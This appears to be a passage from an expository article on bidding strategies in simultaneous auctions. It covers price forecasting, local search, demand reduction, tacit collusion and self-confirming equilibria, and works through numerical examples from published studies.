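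This is a worst case, and it can be large compared with what bidders earn. In *The Price of Independence in Simultaneous Auctions*, Mayer, Sodomka and Greenwald (2013) simulated a scheduling auction with five time slots and eight bidders, in which a completed job was worth at most 50 and a bidder expected a surplus of about 4. If the maximum payment were also 50, errors of 0.01 would allow a gain of up to 3.

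The bound is also hard to apply to forecasts found by simulation. The search procedure described earlier tests each good separately, so it could accept a forecast with the error shown in the table. The formula also omits the further loss that arises when bidders respond less than optimally to their forecasts.

### Marginal values and other practical rules

Finding the optimal bids can be difficult even with a perfect forecast. Cai and Papadimitriou prove that just checking whether a set of bids is optimal can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible settings of its variables. No known method does this efficiently for large formulas. In their construction, each of n goods has a rival bid that is about equally likely to be 1 or 3, which gives 2^n combinations of prices. Whether the bidder should buy one further good depends on how many of those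 combinations satisfy the formula. Checking can be this hard even if each of the other bidders values a set of goods at the sum of the goods' individual values.

The difficulty is less severe with few goods, since five goods make only 32 possible bundles. Wellman and colleagues tested several rules that approximate the optimal bids. The simplest start from a good's marginal value, which is how much having the good would add to the bidder's surplus if it could buy the others at forecast prices:

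marginal value = (best surplus if the good is free) − (best surplus if the good is unavailable)

Suppose the bidder expects another good to cost 2. If the two goods are worth 10 together and nothing separately, the marginal value of the first good is 8 − 0 = 8. If either good is worth 10 and a second adds nothing, the marginal value is 10 − 8 = 2, because the bidder could buy the other good instead.

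A marginal-value bidder bids its marginal value for each good. If it forecasts prices as probabilities, it can either calculate marginal values at the average forecast prices or calculate them at many possible prices and average the results.

The method's weakness is that a bidder in a one-shot auction can't buy the other good after seeing its price. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two goods and values either at 10, and the highest rival bid on each is equally likely to be 1 or 3, independently of the other. Under both versions of marginal-value bidding, it bids 2 on each good. It wins neither good a quarter of the time and pays for both another quarter of the time, so its average surplus is 6.5. If it instead bid 10 on one good and nothing on the other, it would always win one good, at an average price of 2, for an average surplus of 8.

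Local search finds this better solution by adjusting one bid at a time. With all the other bids fixed, the bidder in effect faces a single second-price auction, in which the best bid is the average amount that winning the good would add to the value of what it wins elsewhere. In the example, the search might start from bids of 2 and 2:

1. The bidder wins good 2 half the time, so good 1 adds 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The bid on good 1 rises to 5, and the average surplus rises to 7.5.
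2. The bidder now always wins good 1, so good 2 adds nothing. The bid on good 2 falls to 0, and the surplus rises to 8.
3. Good 1 now always adds 10, so the bid on it rises to 10. The surplus stays at 8, and further passes change nothing.

The result depends on where the search starts, because the search can stop at bids that can't be improved by changing just one of them. When the two goods are worth 10 only as a pair, raising one bid alone from zero gains nothing, so a search that starts from bids of zero stays there. If the search starts from the marginal values of 8 and 8, the bidder wins both goods and gains 6 on average.

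Wellman and colleagues compared three rules with the optimal bids in a scheduling auction with five bidders and five slots.

| Rule | How the bidder chooses bids | Profit as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average marginal value | Averages each good's marginal value over 64 sampled sets of prices | 66.1% |
| Candidate evaluation | Generates several sets of bids with other rules and picks the one with the highest expected surplus | 94.5% |
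| Local search | Adjusts one bid at a time | 98.8% |

These rules used a separate forecast for each good, as if prices were independent. Mayer and colleagues developed a version of local search that uses a joint forecast. They approximated the joint distribution with a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, because a full table for five goods with 50 possible prices each would need more than 300 million entries. They compared the average expected surplus of the two versions over 1,000 random sets of values.

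| Slots | Bidders | Slots each bidder needs | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 8.98 | 9.70 | +8% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 to 10 | 6.56 | 6.68 | +2% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 to 5 | 4.02 | 4.01 | −0.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 6.02 | 6.01 | −0.2% |

The joint forecast helped in the two auctions where prices were most strongly correlated. With two bidders, for example, prices are correlated because a single rival's job determines the highest rival bid on every slot.

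### A correct forecast with a poor bidding rule

A forecast is self-confirming for a particular bidding rule, which need not be a good one. For example, suppose every bidder bids zero on every good, whatever the forecast. A forecast that all rival bids will be zero is then exactly right. But any bidder could win every good for nothing by bidding 1 on each, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

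The same can happen with more plausible rules. If everyone bids average marginal values, a simulation may find a forecast that correctly predicts the resulting bids. A bidder could still use that forecast to find better bids, and the forecast would no longer be correct once bidders did so. Only a forecast that is self-confirming for an optimal rule gives an equilibrium.

Wellman and colleagues therefore calculated a separate forecast for each rule. They used the earlier search procedure, mixing the old forecast with the new results at each pass, and recorded either closing prices or highest rival bids. In one auction, the procedure brought the distance for each good below 0.01 for every rule they tried.

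### Experiments with complements and substitutes

Wellman and colleagues used empirical game analysis to test combinations of rules and forecasts in five second-price auctions. In three of them, bidders had jobs of random length to schedule, so the slots were mainly complements. In the other two, the goods were identical. A bidder's first unit was worth a random amount from 0 to 127, and each further unit was worth a random amount between zero and the value of the previous unit.

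| Type of auction | Goods | Bidders | Strategies | Combinations simulated | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 4 | 34 | 1,165 | 1.76% |
| Scheduling | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5,219 | 1.88% |
| Scheduling | 5 | 8 | 29 | 9,096 | 0.03% |
| Identical goods | 5 | 3 | 32 | 608 | 10.16% |
| Identical goods | 5 | 5 | 34 | 13,197 | 2.62% |

They simulated each combination at least a million times. In each auction, they found exactly one equilibrium in which all bidders use the same probabilities to choose among the strategies. They could not rule out others, because they had simulated only a small share of the combinations.

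Of the 44 strategies tried across the five auctions, only seven appeared in any equilibrium. Versions of local search with their own self-confirming forecasts were the main strategies in four of the five equilibria. In the remaining auction, a bidder that switched from the equilibrium to such a strategy would have lost only a little.

The results also favour forecasts of rival bids over forecasts of closing prices. Of the twelve strategies that ranked among the best four in at least one auction, eleven used the highest rival bids. The twelfth did well in one of the auctions for identical goods but less well elsewhere.

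Using a forecast calculated for a different rule did not always hurt. Some equilibrium strategies combined such a forecast with local search or candidate evaluation. This is compatible with the theorem, which requires a forecast to match rivals' actual bids, regardless of how the bidder obtained it.

Average-marginal-value bidding did surprisingly well in the scheduling auctions and was the only rule without explicit optimization to appear in an equilibrium. It did poorly when the goods were identical, where it has the weakness described above.

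In the earlier experiments with ascending auctions, the best strategies for complements did very badly with identical goods, and vice versa. In the sealed-bid format, local search with self-confirming forecasts did well with both. One likely reason is that a bid in one second-price sealed-bid auction cannot raise the price in another, so bidders have no need to reduce their demand. In the 2017 journal version of the article, Wellman and colleagues report that one such strategy finds near-optimal bids and outperforms every rule previously studied in these auctions.

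All five experiments used second-price auctions. The theorem also covers first-price auctions, but the local search rule would need to change because the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid. If a bidder bid the full value a good added to its winnings, it would gain nothing by winning that good, so it would have to weigh a lower price against a smaller chance of winning.

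## When the bidder's own influence on prices matters

A bidder can act on a correct price forecast and still do badly. In an ascending auction, bidding on more goods usually raises the price of all of them. A forecast of closing prices does not show how much lower those prices would be if the bidder bid on fewer goods.

### Conceding one good to get the other cheaply

Pacaud and colleagues illustrated this in 2022 with an auction of two goods. Bidder 1 values each good at 10 and the pair at 20. The rival values each good at 8. Whenever the rival holds neither good, it bids on the cheaper one as long as the price is below 8. Once it holds one good, it stops bidding. The bid increment is very small.

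Suppose bidder 1 forecasts a price of 8 for each good. At those prices, winning one good would give it a surplus of 2 and winning both would give it 4, so it bids on both. Each time it outbids the rival on one good, the rival moves to the other, and both prices climb to about 8. Bidder 1 wins both goods, pays about 16 and earns about 4, and its forecast was correct.

Bidder 1 could instead bid on one good and leave the other to the rival. The auction would then end almost at once, with both prices near zero. Bidder 1 would earn nearly 10, and the rival would earn nearly 8 instead of nothing.

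Write h for the value of each good to bidder 1 and ℓ for its value to the rival:

surplus from competing for both = 2(h − ℓ)

surplus from conceding one = h

Conceding is better when h is greater than 2(h − ℓ), which means ℓ is more than half of h. The table shows both options when h is 10.

| Rival's value for each good | Surplus from competing | Surplus from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
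| 2 | 16 | 10 | Compete |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | Compete |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | Concede |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | Concede |

If bidder 1 concedes, it loses a good worth h but saves ℓ on each of the two goods. The saving grows with the number of goods. If there were five goods and the rival still wanted only one, bidder 1 would save 5ℓ by giving up one good, so it should concede whenever the rival's value exceeded a fifth of its own.

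Bidder 1 cannot identify the better choice from a single price forecast. At a forecast price of 8, bidder 1 would calculate that conceding and taking one good yields a surplus of 2. The true surplus is nearly 10, because the price reaches 8 only if bidder 1 competes. If the forecast were instead close to zero for both goods, which is what they would cost after a concession, the pair would seem to offer a surplus of nearly 20, so bidder 1 would compete and drive the prices up to 8.

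Whenever both forecast prices are below 10, the price-prediction rule picks both goods. Bidder 1 would give up one of them only if it wrongly expected that good to cost 10 or more. With forecasts of 0 and 10, for example, it would bid only on the first good and earn nearly 10, more than twice what it earns with the correct forecast. Forecasting probabilities instead of single prices would make no difference, since the correct distribution puts all the probability on prices of about 8.

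Pacaud and colleagues ran this auction with a range of values for the rival. Straightforward bidding, market-clearing forecasts and self-confirming distributions all led bidder 1 to compete for both goods every time, even where conceding would have been much more profitable.

### Demand reduction and tacit deals

Demand reduction means bidding on fewer goods than one wants at current prices in order to keep prices low. It lowers the seller's revenue and can also leave goods with bidders who value them less than others do. In the example, the seller receives almost nothing instead of 16, and the rival gets a good that is worth more to bidder 1. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* shows the same inefficiency under several pricing rules. Large bidders reduce their bids for additional units, so they sometimes lose those units to smaller bidders who value them less.

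Sellers can use the same tactic in reverse. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* describes a US auction in which television stations sold their spectrum. Owners of several stations had an incentive to withhold some and so raise the price of the rest. In simulations, this increased payments to stations by as much as 42.4%.

Demand reduction works best when rivals hold back too. Weber (1997), in *Making More from Less*, points to examples in the FCC's first auction of licences for broadband personal communications services. The rules barred bidders from communicating outside the auction, so any deal had to be made through the bids. Some bidders in FCC auctions used the last three digits of a bid, which hardly affect its cost, to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate. The FCC fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for this in 1997.

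Bidders can also reach a deal without codes. Brusco and Lopomo (2002), in *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects*, prove that in some equilibria bidders divide the goods among themselves at low prices. Each bidder sticks to the deal because breaking it would lead to normal competition.

*Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) gives examples with two bidders who do not know each other's values. In one, goods A and B are worth 96 and 72 to bidder 1, and 6 and 54 to bidder 2. If the bidders compete, bidder 1 wins both goods for a total of 60 and earns 108. In the collusive equilibrium, each bidder first bids on the good it values more and stops if nobody else bids on that good. Bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B, each for the minimum bid of 1.

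Bidder 1 then earns only 95, so with hindsight it should have competed. But it did not know that bidder 2's values were so low. If all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, competing against a rival that prefers B would earn bidder 1 about 75 on average, so accepting the deal is better.

If both bidders prefer the same good, they bid on it until one of them switches to the other. Suppose A and B are worth 38 and 8 to bidder 1, and 36 and 29 to bidder 2. Both start by bidding on A. When its price reaches 8, bidder 2 switches to B, where it can earn 28 by paying 1. Raising its bid on A to 9 would earn it at most 27. A sells for 8 and B for 1, whereas under competition they would sell for 36 and 8.

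Bidders can still make such deals when the goods are worth more together. If the pair were worth an extra 101 to each bidder, competition would raise its price by the same 101, so neither would lose anything by splitting the goods. In Brusco and Lopomo's most collusive equilibrium, no bidder ever obtains the extra value of a complete set.

Brusco and Lopomo find that the scope for collusion narrows as the number of bidders per good rises. With two goods and five bidders, three bidders would get nothing from a deal and so have no reason to respect it. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested the finding in the laboratory, with groups that stayed together for up to 25 auctions of two goods. Pairs of bidders often colluded, especially once they had experience, but there was no evidence of collusion in groups of five.

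Collusion also depends on the auction format. *On Some Collusive and Signaling Equilibria in Ascending Auctions for Multiple Objects* compares the usual format with a "Japanese" auction, in which prices rise automatically and bidders can only decide when to drop out. Many of the collusive equilibria disappear in the Japanese auction, although some that rely on retaliation survive.

### A separate forecast for each number of goods

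One remedy is to forecast a different price for each number of goods the bidder might try to win. In the example with values of 10 and 8, the correct forecast would be about 0 if bidder 1 tried to win one good and 8 each if it tried to win two. Bidder 1 could then see that it would earn nearly 10 by trying for one good and only 4 by trying for both.

Wellman and colleagues tested such forecasts in 2008, in ascending auctions with five bidders and five identical goods. They drew the bidders' values as in the later sealed-bid experiments with identical goods. A bidder using the forecasts chose the number of goods that offered the largest surplus at the forecast prices, then bid on whichever goods were currently cheapest.

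A forecast of this kind is self-confirming if, for each number of goods, it equals the average closing price when one bidder tries to win that many and all the others use the forecast to bid. Wellman and colleagues found such forecasts with a version of their usual search, in which one bidder ignored its own values and tried to win one good, then two, up to five. In all their experiments, the forecasts settled within 30 batches of 10,000 simulated auctions.

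They compared this strategy with a much simpler one that uses no forecast. The bidder ranks the goods from cheapest to most expensive and bids on the good in position k only if

(value of the kth unit) − (ask price) ≥ κ × (k − 1)

The number κ sets how strongly the bidder holds back. Suppose κ is 16, every ask price is 20, and the bidder's first four units are worth 90, 60, 45 and 30. A straightforward bidder would want all four. Under the rule, the second unit must be worth at least 16 more than its price, and it is worth 40 more. The third must be worth at least 32 more but is worth only 25 more, so the bidder stops at two.

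Wellman and colleagues included 47 versions of this rule, with κ between 1 and 120, among 51 candidate strategies. They simulated 16,542 of the 3.48 million possible combinations. In 96% of these, the most profitable switch they found was to a version of the rule with κ between 10 and 22. Switching to the self-confirming forecast was best in only 14 combinations.

The table shows the results when all five bidders used the same strategy.

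| Strategy | Average surplus per bidder | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | Most a bidder could gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 34.3 | 100% | 1.45 |
| Simple demand reduction, κ = 16 | 45.8 | 98.6% | 0.001 |
| Self-confirming forecast for each number of goods | 52.1 | 93.8% | 2.86 |

Bidders earned the most when they all used the self-confirming forecast, because it made all of them hold back. But any one of them could have gained 5.5% by switching to simple demand reduction, so the arrangement is unstable. With κ at 16, bidders had almost nothing to gain by switching to any other candidate.

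Wellman and colleagues suggest that the forecasting strategy bids on too few goods because it overestimates how much bidding on one more good now would raise prices. Its simulated bidder chooses a number of goods and sticks to it until the end, whereas a real bidder reconsiders in every round. The strategy also does not adapt to rivals who behave differently from those in the simulations.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, since a single forecasting strategy faced 47 settings of the simple rule. The best setting would probably differ in another auction, and Wellman and colleagues had no general method for finding it. Still, the result shows that including the bidder's own effect on prices in a forecast is not enough if the bidder treats a provisional choice as final.

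### Simulating the consequences of each bid

Another approach is to work out what is likely to happen after each possible bid, including rivals' responses. Pacaud and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which board-game programs also use. It builds a tree of possible future states of the auction and explores the promising branches most thoroughly. Each state records current prices, who holds each good, and how many goods each bidder may still pursue.

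The 2023 version by Pacaud and colleagues assumes that all bidders know one another's values and budgets. Before the auction starts, it calculates the averaged price forecast described earlier. Whenever the bidder has to bid, the program repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current state, the program moves down the tree one round at a time. In each round, every bidder independently chooses the set of goods with the highest score, and the program picks the winner of any tie at random.
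2. **Expand.** When the program reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state along with up to 20 options for each bidder. One option is always to pass. The others are the sets of goods that offer the largest surplus at the forecast prices.
3. **Simulate.** The program plays the auction to its end from that state, with every bidder using price-prediction bidding and the small random shifts in forecasts mentioned earlier.
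4. **Update.** It records each bidder's final surplus at every state it passed through on the way down.

The score in the first step is

score = r/n + d × √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried this option, r is the total surplus that followed, and N is the number of times it has tried any option in the same state. The range d is the difference between the highest and lowest surplus seen after this option, or the bid increment if that is larger. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. When time runs out, the bidder makes the bid with the highest average surplus, then searches again in the next round.

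The price forecast still matters in the second and third steps. With eleven goods there are 2,048 possible sets to bid on, and the forecast narrows them to 19. It also keeps the simulated auctions realistic. If simulated bidders chose at random, they would rarely all pass in the same round, and prices would rise to absurd levels.

But the forecast no longer determines the bid. In the example with values of 10 and 8, a simulated bidder 1 that forecasts a price of 8 for each good would always resume competing for both, so the simulations alone would not show the benefit of conceding. The program can find that benefit because passing is always an option. If both bidders pass when each holds one good, the auction ends and the program records a surplus of nearly 10 for bidder 1. In a version of this example where the rival's budget set its limit, the bidder using tree search conceded exactly when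 it should have.

The program can also give extra weight to losses by multiplying every negative surplus by 1 + α. In the main tests α was 7, so a loss of 1 counted as 8.

### Results with four bidders and eleven goods

Pacaud and colleagues tested the search in 1,000 simulated auctions with four bidders and eleven goods. They drew values at random so that goods could be complements or substitutes, and gave each bidder a budget between 10 and 40. Bidders could never increase the number of goods they were pursuing. Each program had 150 seconds to choose a bid.

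The table compares auctions in which all four bidders used the same strategy, with the results for the 2023 tree search set to 100.

| Strategy used by all four bidders | Average surplus | Average price per good won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (2023) | 100 | 100 |
| Market-clearing forecast | 88 | 63 |
| Earlier tree search (2022) | 60 | 170 |
| Self-confirming distributions | 25 | 235 |
| Straightforward bidding | Negative | 298 |

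Bidders earned 3.94 times as much when they all used tree search as when they all used self-confirming distributions. The tree-search bidders made no explicit agreement, but their searches led them to divide all eleven goods among themselves at low prices. Bidders who shared a market-clearing forecast paid even less, but they left 28% of the goods unsold, and a single tree-search bidder could easily exploit them. In every pairing of tree search with another strategy, a bidder gained by switching to tree search, so it is an equilibrium among these five strategies for everyone to use tree search.

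The factor of 3.94 mostly reflects how well bidders do when they all hold back. Tree search had a much smaller advantage against a mixed group of three rivals, one using the 2022 search, one using a market-clearing forecast and one using self-confirming distributions. Against this group, a bidder earned 9% more with the 2023 search than with self-confirming distributions, and 4% more than with the 2022 search.

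The tests may also have put self-confirming forecasts at an unusual disadvantage. Wellman and colleagues designed these forecasts for auctions where bidders are uncertain about one another's values, and that uncertainty helps such forecasts to exist. In these tests the bidders knew one another's values, so only random tie-breaks could make prices vary. Pacaud and colleagues do not report how often the search for a self-confirming distribution succeeded.

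Tree search also reduced the risk of paying too much for part of a bundle. When all four bidders used it, none made a loss. Against straightforward bidders, who push prices up the most, a tree-search bidder made a loss in 4.4% of auctions, with losses averaging only 0.07 per auction. Against bidders using self-confirming distributions, it was about 28 times less likely to make a loss than another bidder using those distributions.

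These results depended on the number of options allowed per bidder and on α. Allowing 20 options instead of five halved the frequency of losses against straightforward bidders. Raising the limit as far as 1,000 gradually reduced average surplus, because the program had less time to examine each option. A higher α made losses rarer but bidders more cautious. At an α of 12, a bidder facing two straightforward bidders and one tree-search bidder gained almost nothing by switching from straightforward bidding to tree search. When everyone used tree search, however, this caution kept prices down, and average surplus was 36% higher with an α of 12 than with an α of 0.

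### Rivals with unknown values and budgets

The assumption that bidders know one another's values is strong. Pacaud and colleagues defended it in 2022 by arguing that bidders for spectrum generally have fairly precise estimates. A year later they described such knowledge as very difficult to obtain and presented their results as a benchmark for ideal conditions. They also reported that the 2022 search performed well despite significant errors in the estimates, but left those experiments out of the article for lack of space.

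In 2024, Pacaud and colleagues extended the method to bidders who know only the probabilities of their rivals' values and budgets. They tried three ways of handling the uncertainty:

- **Averages.** The program replaces each rival's values and budget with their averages and searches as before.
- **Separate trees.** It builds one tree for each of several possible combinations of rivals. Each tree then votes for a bid.
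- **A single tree.** It draws a new combination of rivals for every pass through the same tree.

For the last two methods, the program considers three versions of each rival, an average one, a stronger one with higher values, and a weaker one with lower values. Two rivals therefore give nine combinations, each with its own averaged price forecast. The program also learns about rivals' budgets during the auction. If a rival's bids in one round, including those on goods it already holds, add up to 25, its budget must be at least 25.

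All three methods beat price-prediction bidding in the tests mentioned earlier. Switching from one of the three to another never raised a bidder's surplus by more than 6%, so even the simple method of averages did nearly as well as the others. Among the candidates, it was an equilibrium for every bidder to use the single tree, but bidders earned slightly more when they all used separate trees.

Uncertainty reduced what bidders earned. Pacaud and colleagues compared the three methods with a program that had access to the rivals' true values and budgets, and switching to that program was always profitable. Bidders who are unsure about their rivals also forecast different prices from one another, which makes it harder to divide the goods without competing for them. As uncertainty increased, prices rose and losses became more frequent.

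As in the scheduling experiments, bidders still had the correct probabilities. A company that misjudged its rivals' business plans would not have them. Pacaud and colleagues see the most room for improvement in learning about rivals, both before the auction and from their bids in each round. They have also suggested combining the search with neural networks, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did for chess and Go.

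## Several self-confirming forecasts and beliefs that are never tested

An auction can have several self-confirming forecasts, so a bidder that has found one may still have the wrong one if its rivals are using another. A forecast can also be self-confirming only because it discourages everyone from trying the action that would prove it wrong.

### Two correct forecasts for one auction

In the earlier example, two goods are sold in two second-price sealed-bid auctions. Bidder 1 values either one at 12, and bidder 2 values the pair at 20. The earlier section gave one equilibrium, but at least one other has a very different result.

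| | First equilibrium | Second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Rival bids that bidder 1 forecasts | 13 and 13 | 0 and 0 |
| Rival bids that bidder 2 forecasts | 12 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Bidder 1's bids | 12 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Bidder 2's bids | 13 and 13 | 0 and 0 |
| Result | Bidder 2 gets the pair for 12 and gains 8 | Bidder 1 gets both goods for nothing and gains 12 |

In both equilibria, each bidder's forecast is correct and neither bidder could do better. Bidder 1 has no use for a second good, but in the second equilibrium its extra bid costs it nothing and deters bidder 2.

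A bidder can lose money if the bidders prepare for different equilibria. Suppose bidder 1 forecasts rival bids of zero and bids 12 on each good, while bidder 2 forecasts rival bids of 12 on the first good and 0 on the second and bids 13 on each. Bidder 2 wins both goods but pays 24, a loss of 4. Its forecast would have been exactly right in the first equilibrium.

### The five-good case

In the five-good ascending auctions described earlier, one bidder wanted any single good and the others needed the whole set. The set bidders stayed out because they expected the set to cost about 103. Good 1 closed at 1 and the rest at 0, as forecast.

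That expectation combines two beliefs. The first is that the goods close at 1 and 0 when no set bidder takes part, which a million simulated auctions in each pass confirmed. The second is about what the goods would cost if a set bidder competed. No set bidder competed in the simulations, so this belief came entirely from the assumption that all the unobserved prices were equally likely.

Wellman and colleagues note that staying out is still the correct decision. If one good is worth v to the single-good bidder, that bidder moves to the cheapest good whenever it loses one, and gives up only when every price has reached at least v − 1. A set bidder would therefore have to pay at least 5 × (v − 1), and the researchers drew the values so that the set was never worth more than that. If v is 8, for example, a set worth at most 35 would cost at least 35.

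The untested belief was roughly right on average, but only by luck. Since v was equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 49, competition would have driven each good's price to about 25 on average, close to the 25.5 that the set bidders expected for four of the five. But they would have expected 25.5 whatever the single-good bidder's values were.

In the two-good auctions, the same assumption puts the cost of the pair at only 1 + 25.5 = 26.5. Some pairs were worth more than that, so their bidders competed, prices rose and the forecast failed. The search therefore did not settle on that forecast.

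With a small change to the values, the untested belief costs the set bidder the large profit it could make by competing. Suppose the single-good bidder values a good at 4 and the only set bidder values the set at 40. The forecast of 1 and 0 still confirms itself, but so does a second forecast, based on the prices that result when the set bidder competes.

| | Set bidder stays out | Set bidder competes |
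|---|---|---|
| Forecast for good 1 | 1 | 3 or 4, equally likely |
| Forecast for each other good | 0 | 3 |
| Cost of the set that its bidder expects | About 103 | 15.5 |
| Closing prices | As forecast | As forecast |
| Set bidder's average surplus | 0 | 24.5 |

The result of the search depends on the starting forecast. If the search starts from a forecast in which all prices are equally likely, the set bidder never enters, and the search stops at the first forecast. If it starts from the prices that straightforward bidding produces, it stops at the second. Wellman and colleagues report that their results did not appear sensitive to the starting forecast, but this example shows why it is worth trying more than one.

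### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have a general concept for such situations. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a set of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can be wrong about how the others would respond to a choice that nobody makes.

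In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give a small example, simplified from a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution of income, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Luck also affects the citizen's income, so the table gives average payoffs, with the government's first. The government cares about the citizen's payoff and gets an extra 0.5 for fairness if it chooses high redistribution.

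| | Citizen invests | Citizen does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Low redistribution | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| High redistribution | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 |

Under low redistribution the citizen would invest, and both would get 2. But suppose the government believes that the citizen will not invest under either policy. It then expects 1 from low redistribution and 1.5 from high, so it chooses high. The citizen does not invest, as the government predicted, and the government gets the 1.5 it expected. Both are worse off than they would be under low redistribution, and neither sees anything that contradicts the government's belief.

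When a mistaken belief leads someone to act, the results are usually evidence against it. If the government wrongly thought that a new policy would raise investment, it would try the policy and find out. A mistaken belief can last much longer if it prevents action, because there are no results to contradict it. Price forecasts that are too high can last for the same reason.

Laboratory experiments suggest that such errors are large. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders knowingly lose money when they reject ungenerous offers, and that proposers lose three to five times as much because they don't know which other offers responders would accept.

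### When it coincides with Nash equilibrium

Unlike a self-confirming equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium requires each player to be right about how the others would respond to choices that nobody makes. The two are the same when everyone moves at once, because there are no later responses to be wrong about. This is the first theorem in the lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*. The theorem applies to sealed-bid auctions if the bidders learn what their rivals bid.

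When players move in turn, the two concepts can still lead to the same outcomes. Three conditions are enough:

- Players can always tell who departed from the expected course of play.
- Each player has one set of beliefs that justifies everything it does. (This can fail in a large population, where different people in the same role may believe different things.)
- Each player treats its opponents' choices as independent of one another.

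An example with invented payoffs shows why the first condition matters. Two partners each earn 1 if they both keep an agreement. If either breaks it, a third player, who cannot tell which partner broke it, has to give 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. Suppose each partner believes the third player would favour the other. Neither breaks the agreement, so neither discovers that at least one of them is wrong. Keeping the agreement is not a Nash outcome, because the third player must favour one partner at least half the time, and that partner would expect at least 1.5 from breaking it.

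The 1993 article also claimed that the outcomes coincide under a condition weaker than the first. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) disproved this with a counterexample and proved a version with a stricter condition.

However, a Nash outcome is not necessarily good. High redistribution without investment is also a Nash outcome, because the definition allows the citizen to plan not to invest under low redistribution. Carrying out that plan would hurt the citizen, but the government never chooses low redistribution, so the plan is never tested.

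### A trader that misjudges its own influence

The economist Frank Hahn had earlier described a related idea, conjectural equilibrium. In Hahn's model, firms know their current profits but wrongly believe they would earn less if they changed their prices. Almost any price can then persist, because no firm tries another.

The same thing can happen to a trader that tries to allow for its own effect on prices. Suppose it sells q units at a price of 24 − q, and producing them costs q²/2. Each extra unit lowers the price by 1, but the trader believes it lowers the price by s. After each sale, the trader adjusts its forecast to fit the latest price without reconsidering s. Once it settles on a quantity, its price forecast is exactly right.

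| Believed effect of one more unit (s) | Units sold | Forecast price | Actual price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| 1 (correct) | 8 | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 72 |
| 6 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 58.5 |

A trader with s = 0 ignores its influence and earns 72. A trader that greatly overestimates its influence sells too little and earns even less, although its price forecast is just as accurate. To discover the mistake, it would have to sell a different amount and see how the price changes.

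Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, found this sensitivity to beliefs in a simulated market. Traders who took prices as given were in a conjectural equilibrium. The researchers then added a trader that modelled how the others responded to it. The market reliably settled into a conjectural equilibrium again, but which one depended heavily on the new trader's initial belief. Depending on that belief, the trader did better or worse than if it had not modelled the others.

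### Sharing a forecast and exploiting it

When several forecasts are possible, bidders benefit from using the same one, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose bidder A values goods 1 and 2 at 12 and 8, bidder B values each at 9, and each wants only one good. Both use price-prediction bidding with forecast prices of 6 and 4. A expects a larger surplus from good 1 and B from good 2, so they bid on different goods and pay 1 each. If B instead forecasts prices of 4 and 6, it also bids on good 1 first. They compete until B switches to good 2, and A pays 6 or 7.

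This helps explain why bidders with market-clearing forecasts paid so little in the 2023 auction tests by Pacaud and colleagues. The four bidders knew one another's values and ran the same calculation from the same starting prices, so they had identical forecasts and could divide the goods without much competition. Each earned 10.8 on average.

If one of the four bidders switched to tree search, its payoff rose from 10.8 to 21.5. The other three were vulnerable because they had sharply reduced the number of goods they pursued in the first round, and the auction rules did not let them expand again when the tree-search bidder took goods cheaply. The tree-search bidder gave up its options more gradually.

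The gain of 10.7 came more from the rivals' weak position than from any general advantage of tree search. When all four bidders used tree search, each earned only about 12. In groups that mixed the two strategies, a tree-search bidder won 31% of the goods on average, paying 1.53 each, while a bidder with a market-clearing forecast won 18%, paying 2.53 each.

### Testing the belief on purpose

Players may correct untested beliefs by experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine describe results showing that sufficiently patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. They also doubt that Hahn's equilibrium would last in practice, because firms often make small price changes and see what happens to their profits.

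A spectrum bidder has less opportunity to experiment, because a particular set of licences rarely comes up for sale and a failed test could leave the bidder with only part of the set. But a forecaster can easily experiment in simulation by making some bidders pursue the whole set whatever their forecast, much as Wellman and colleagues did with identical goods. In the altered five-good auction, such a test would show that the set costs 15 or 16, not 103.

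A belief about an action has to be tested with that same action. If a set bidder in the five-good auction bid on good 2 alone, the single-good bidder would keep good 1 and not respond. Good 2 would close at 1, which might suggest that the whole set costs 5. The set bidder can learn how the single-good bidder responds to an attempt on all five goods only by making that attempt.

Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which small tests mislead in the other direction. Two countries usually grant monopolies to a foreign investor, who invests one unit in each. Counting the investor's profit, a unit yields 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. In 10% of periods, one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts both units in the other. The data then show an average benefit of 3.3 with a monopoly and 0 without one. If both countries refused together, the investor would still invest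 and each country would yield 4, but the data can't show this if only one country refuses at a time.

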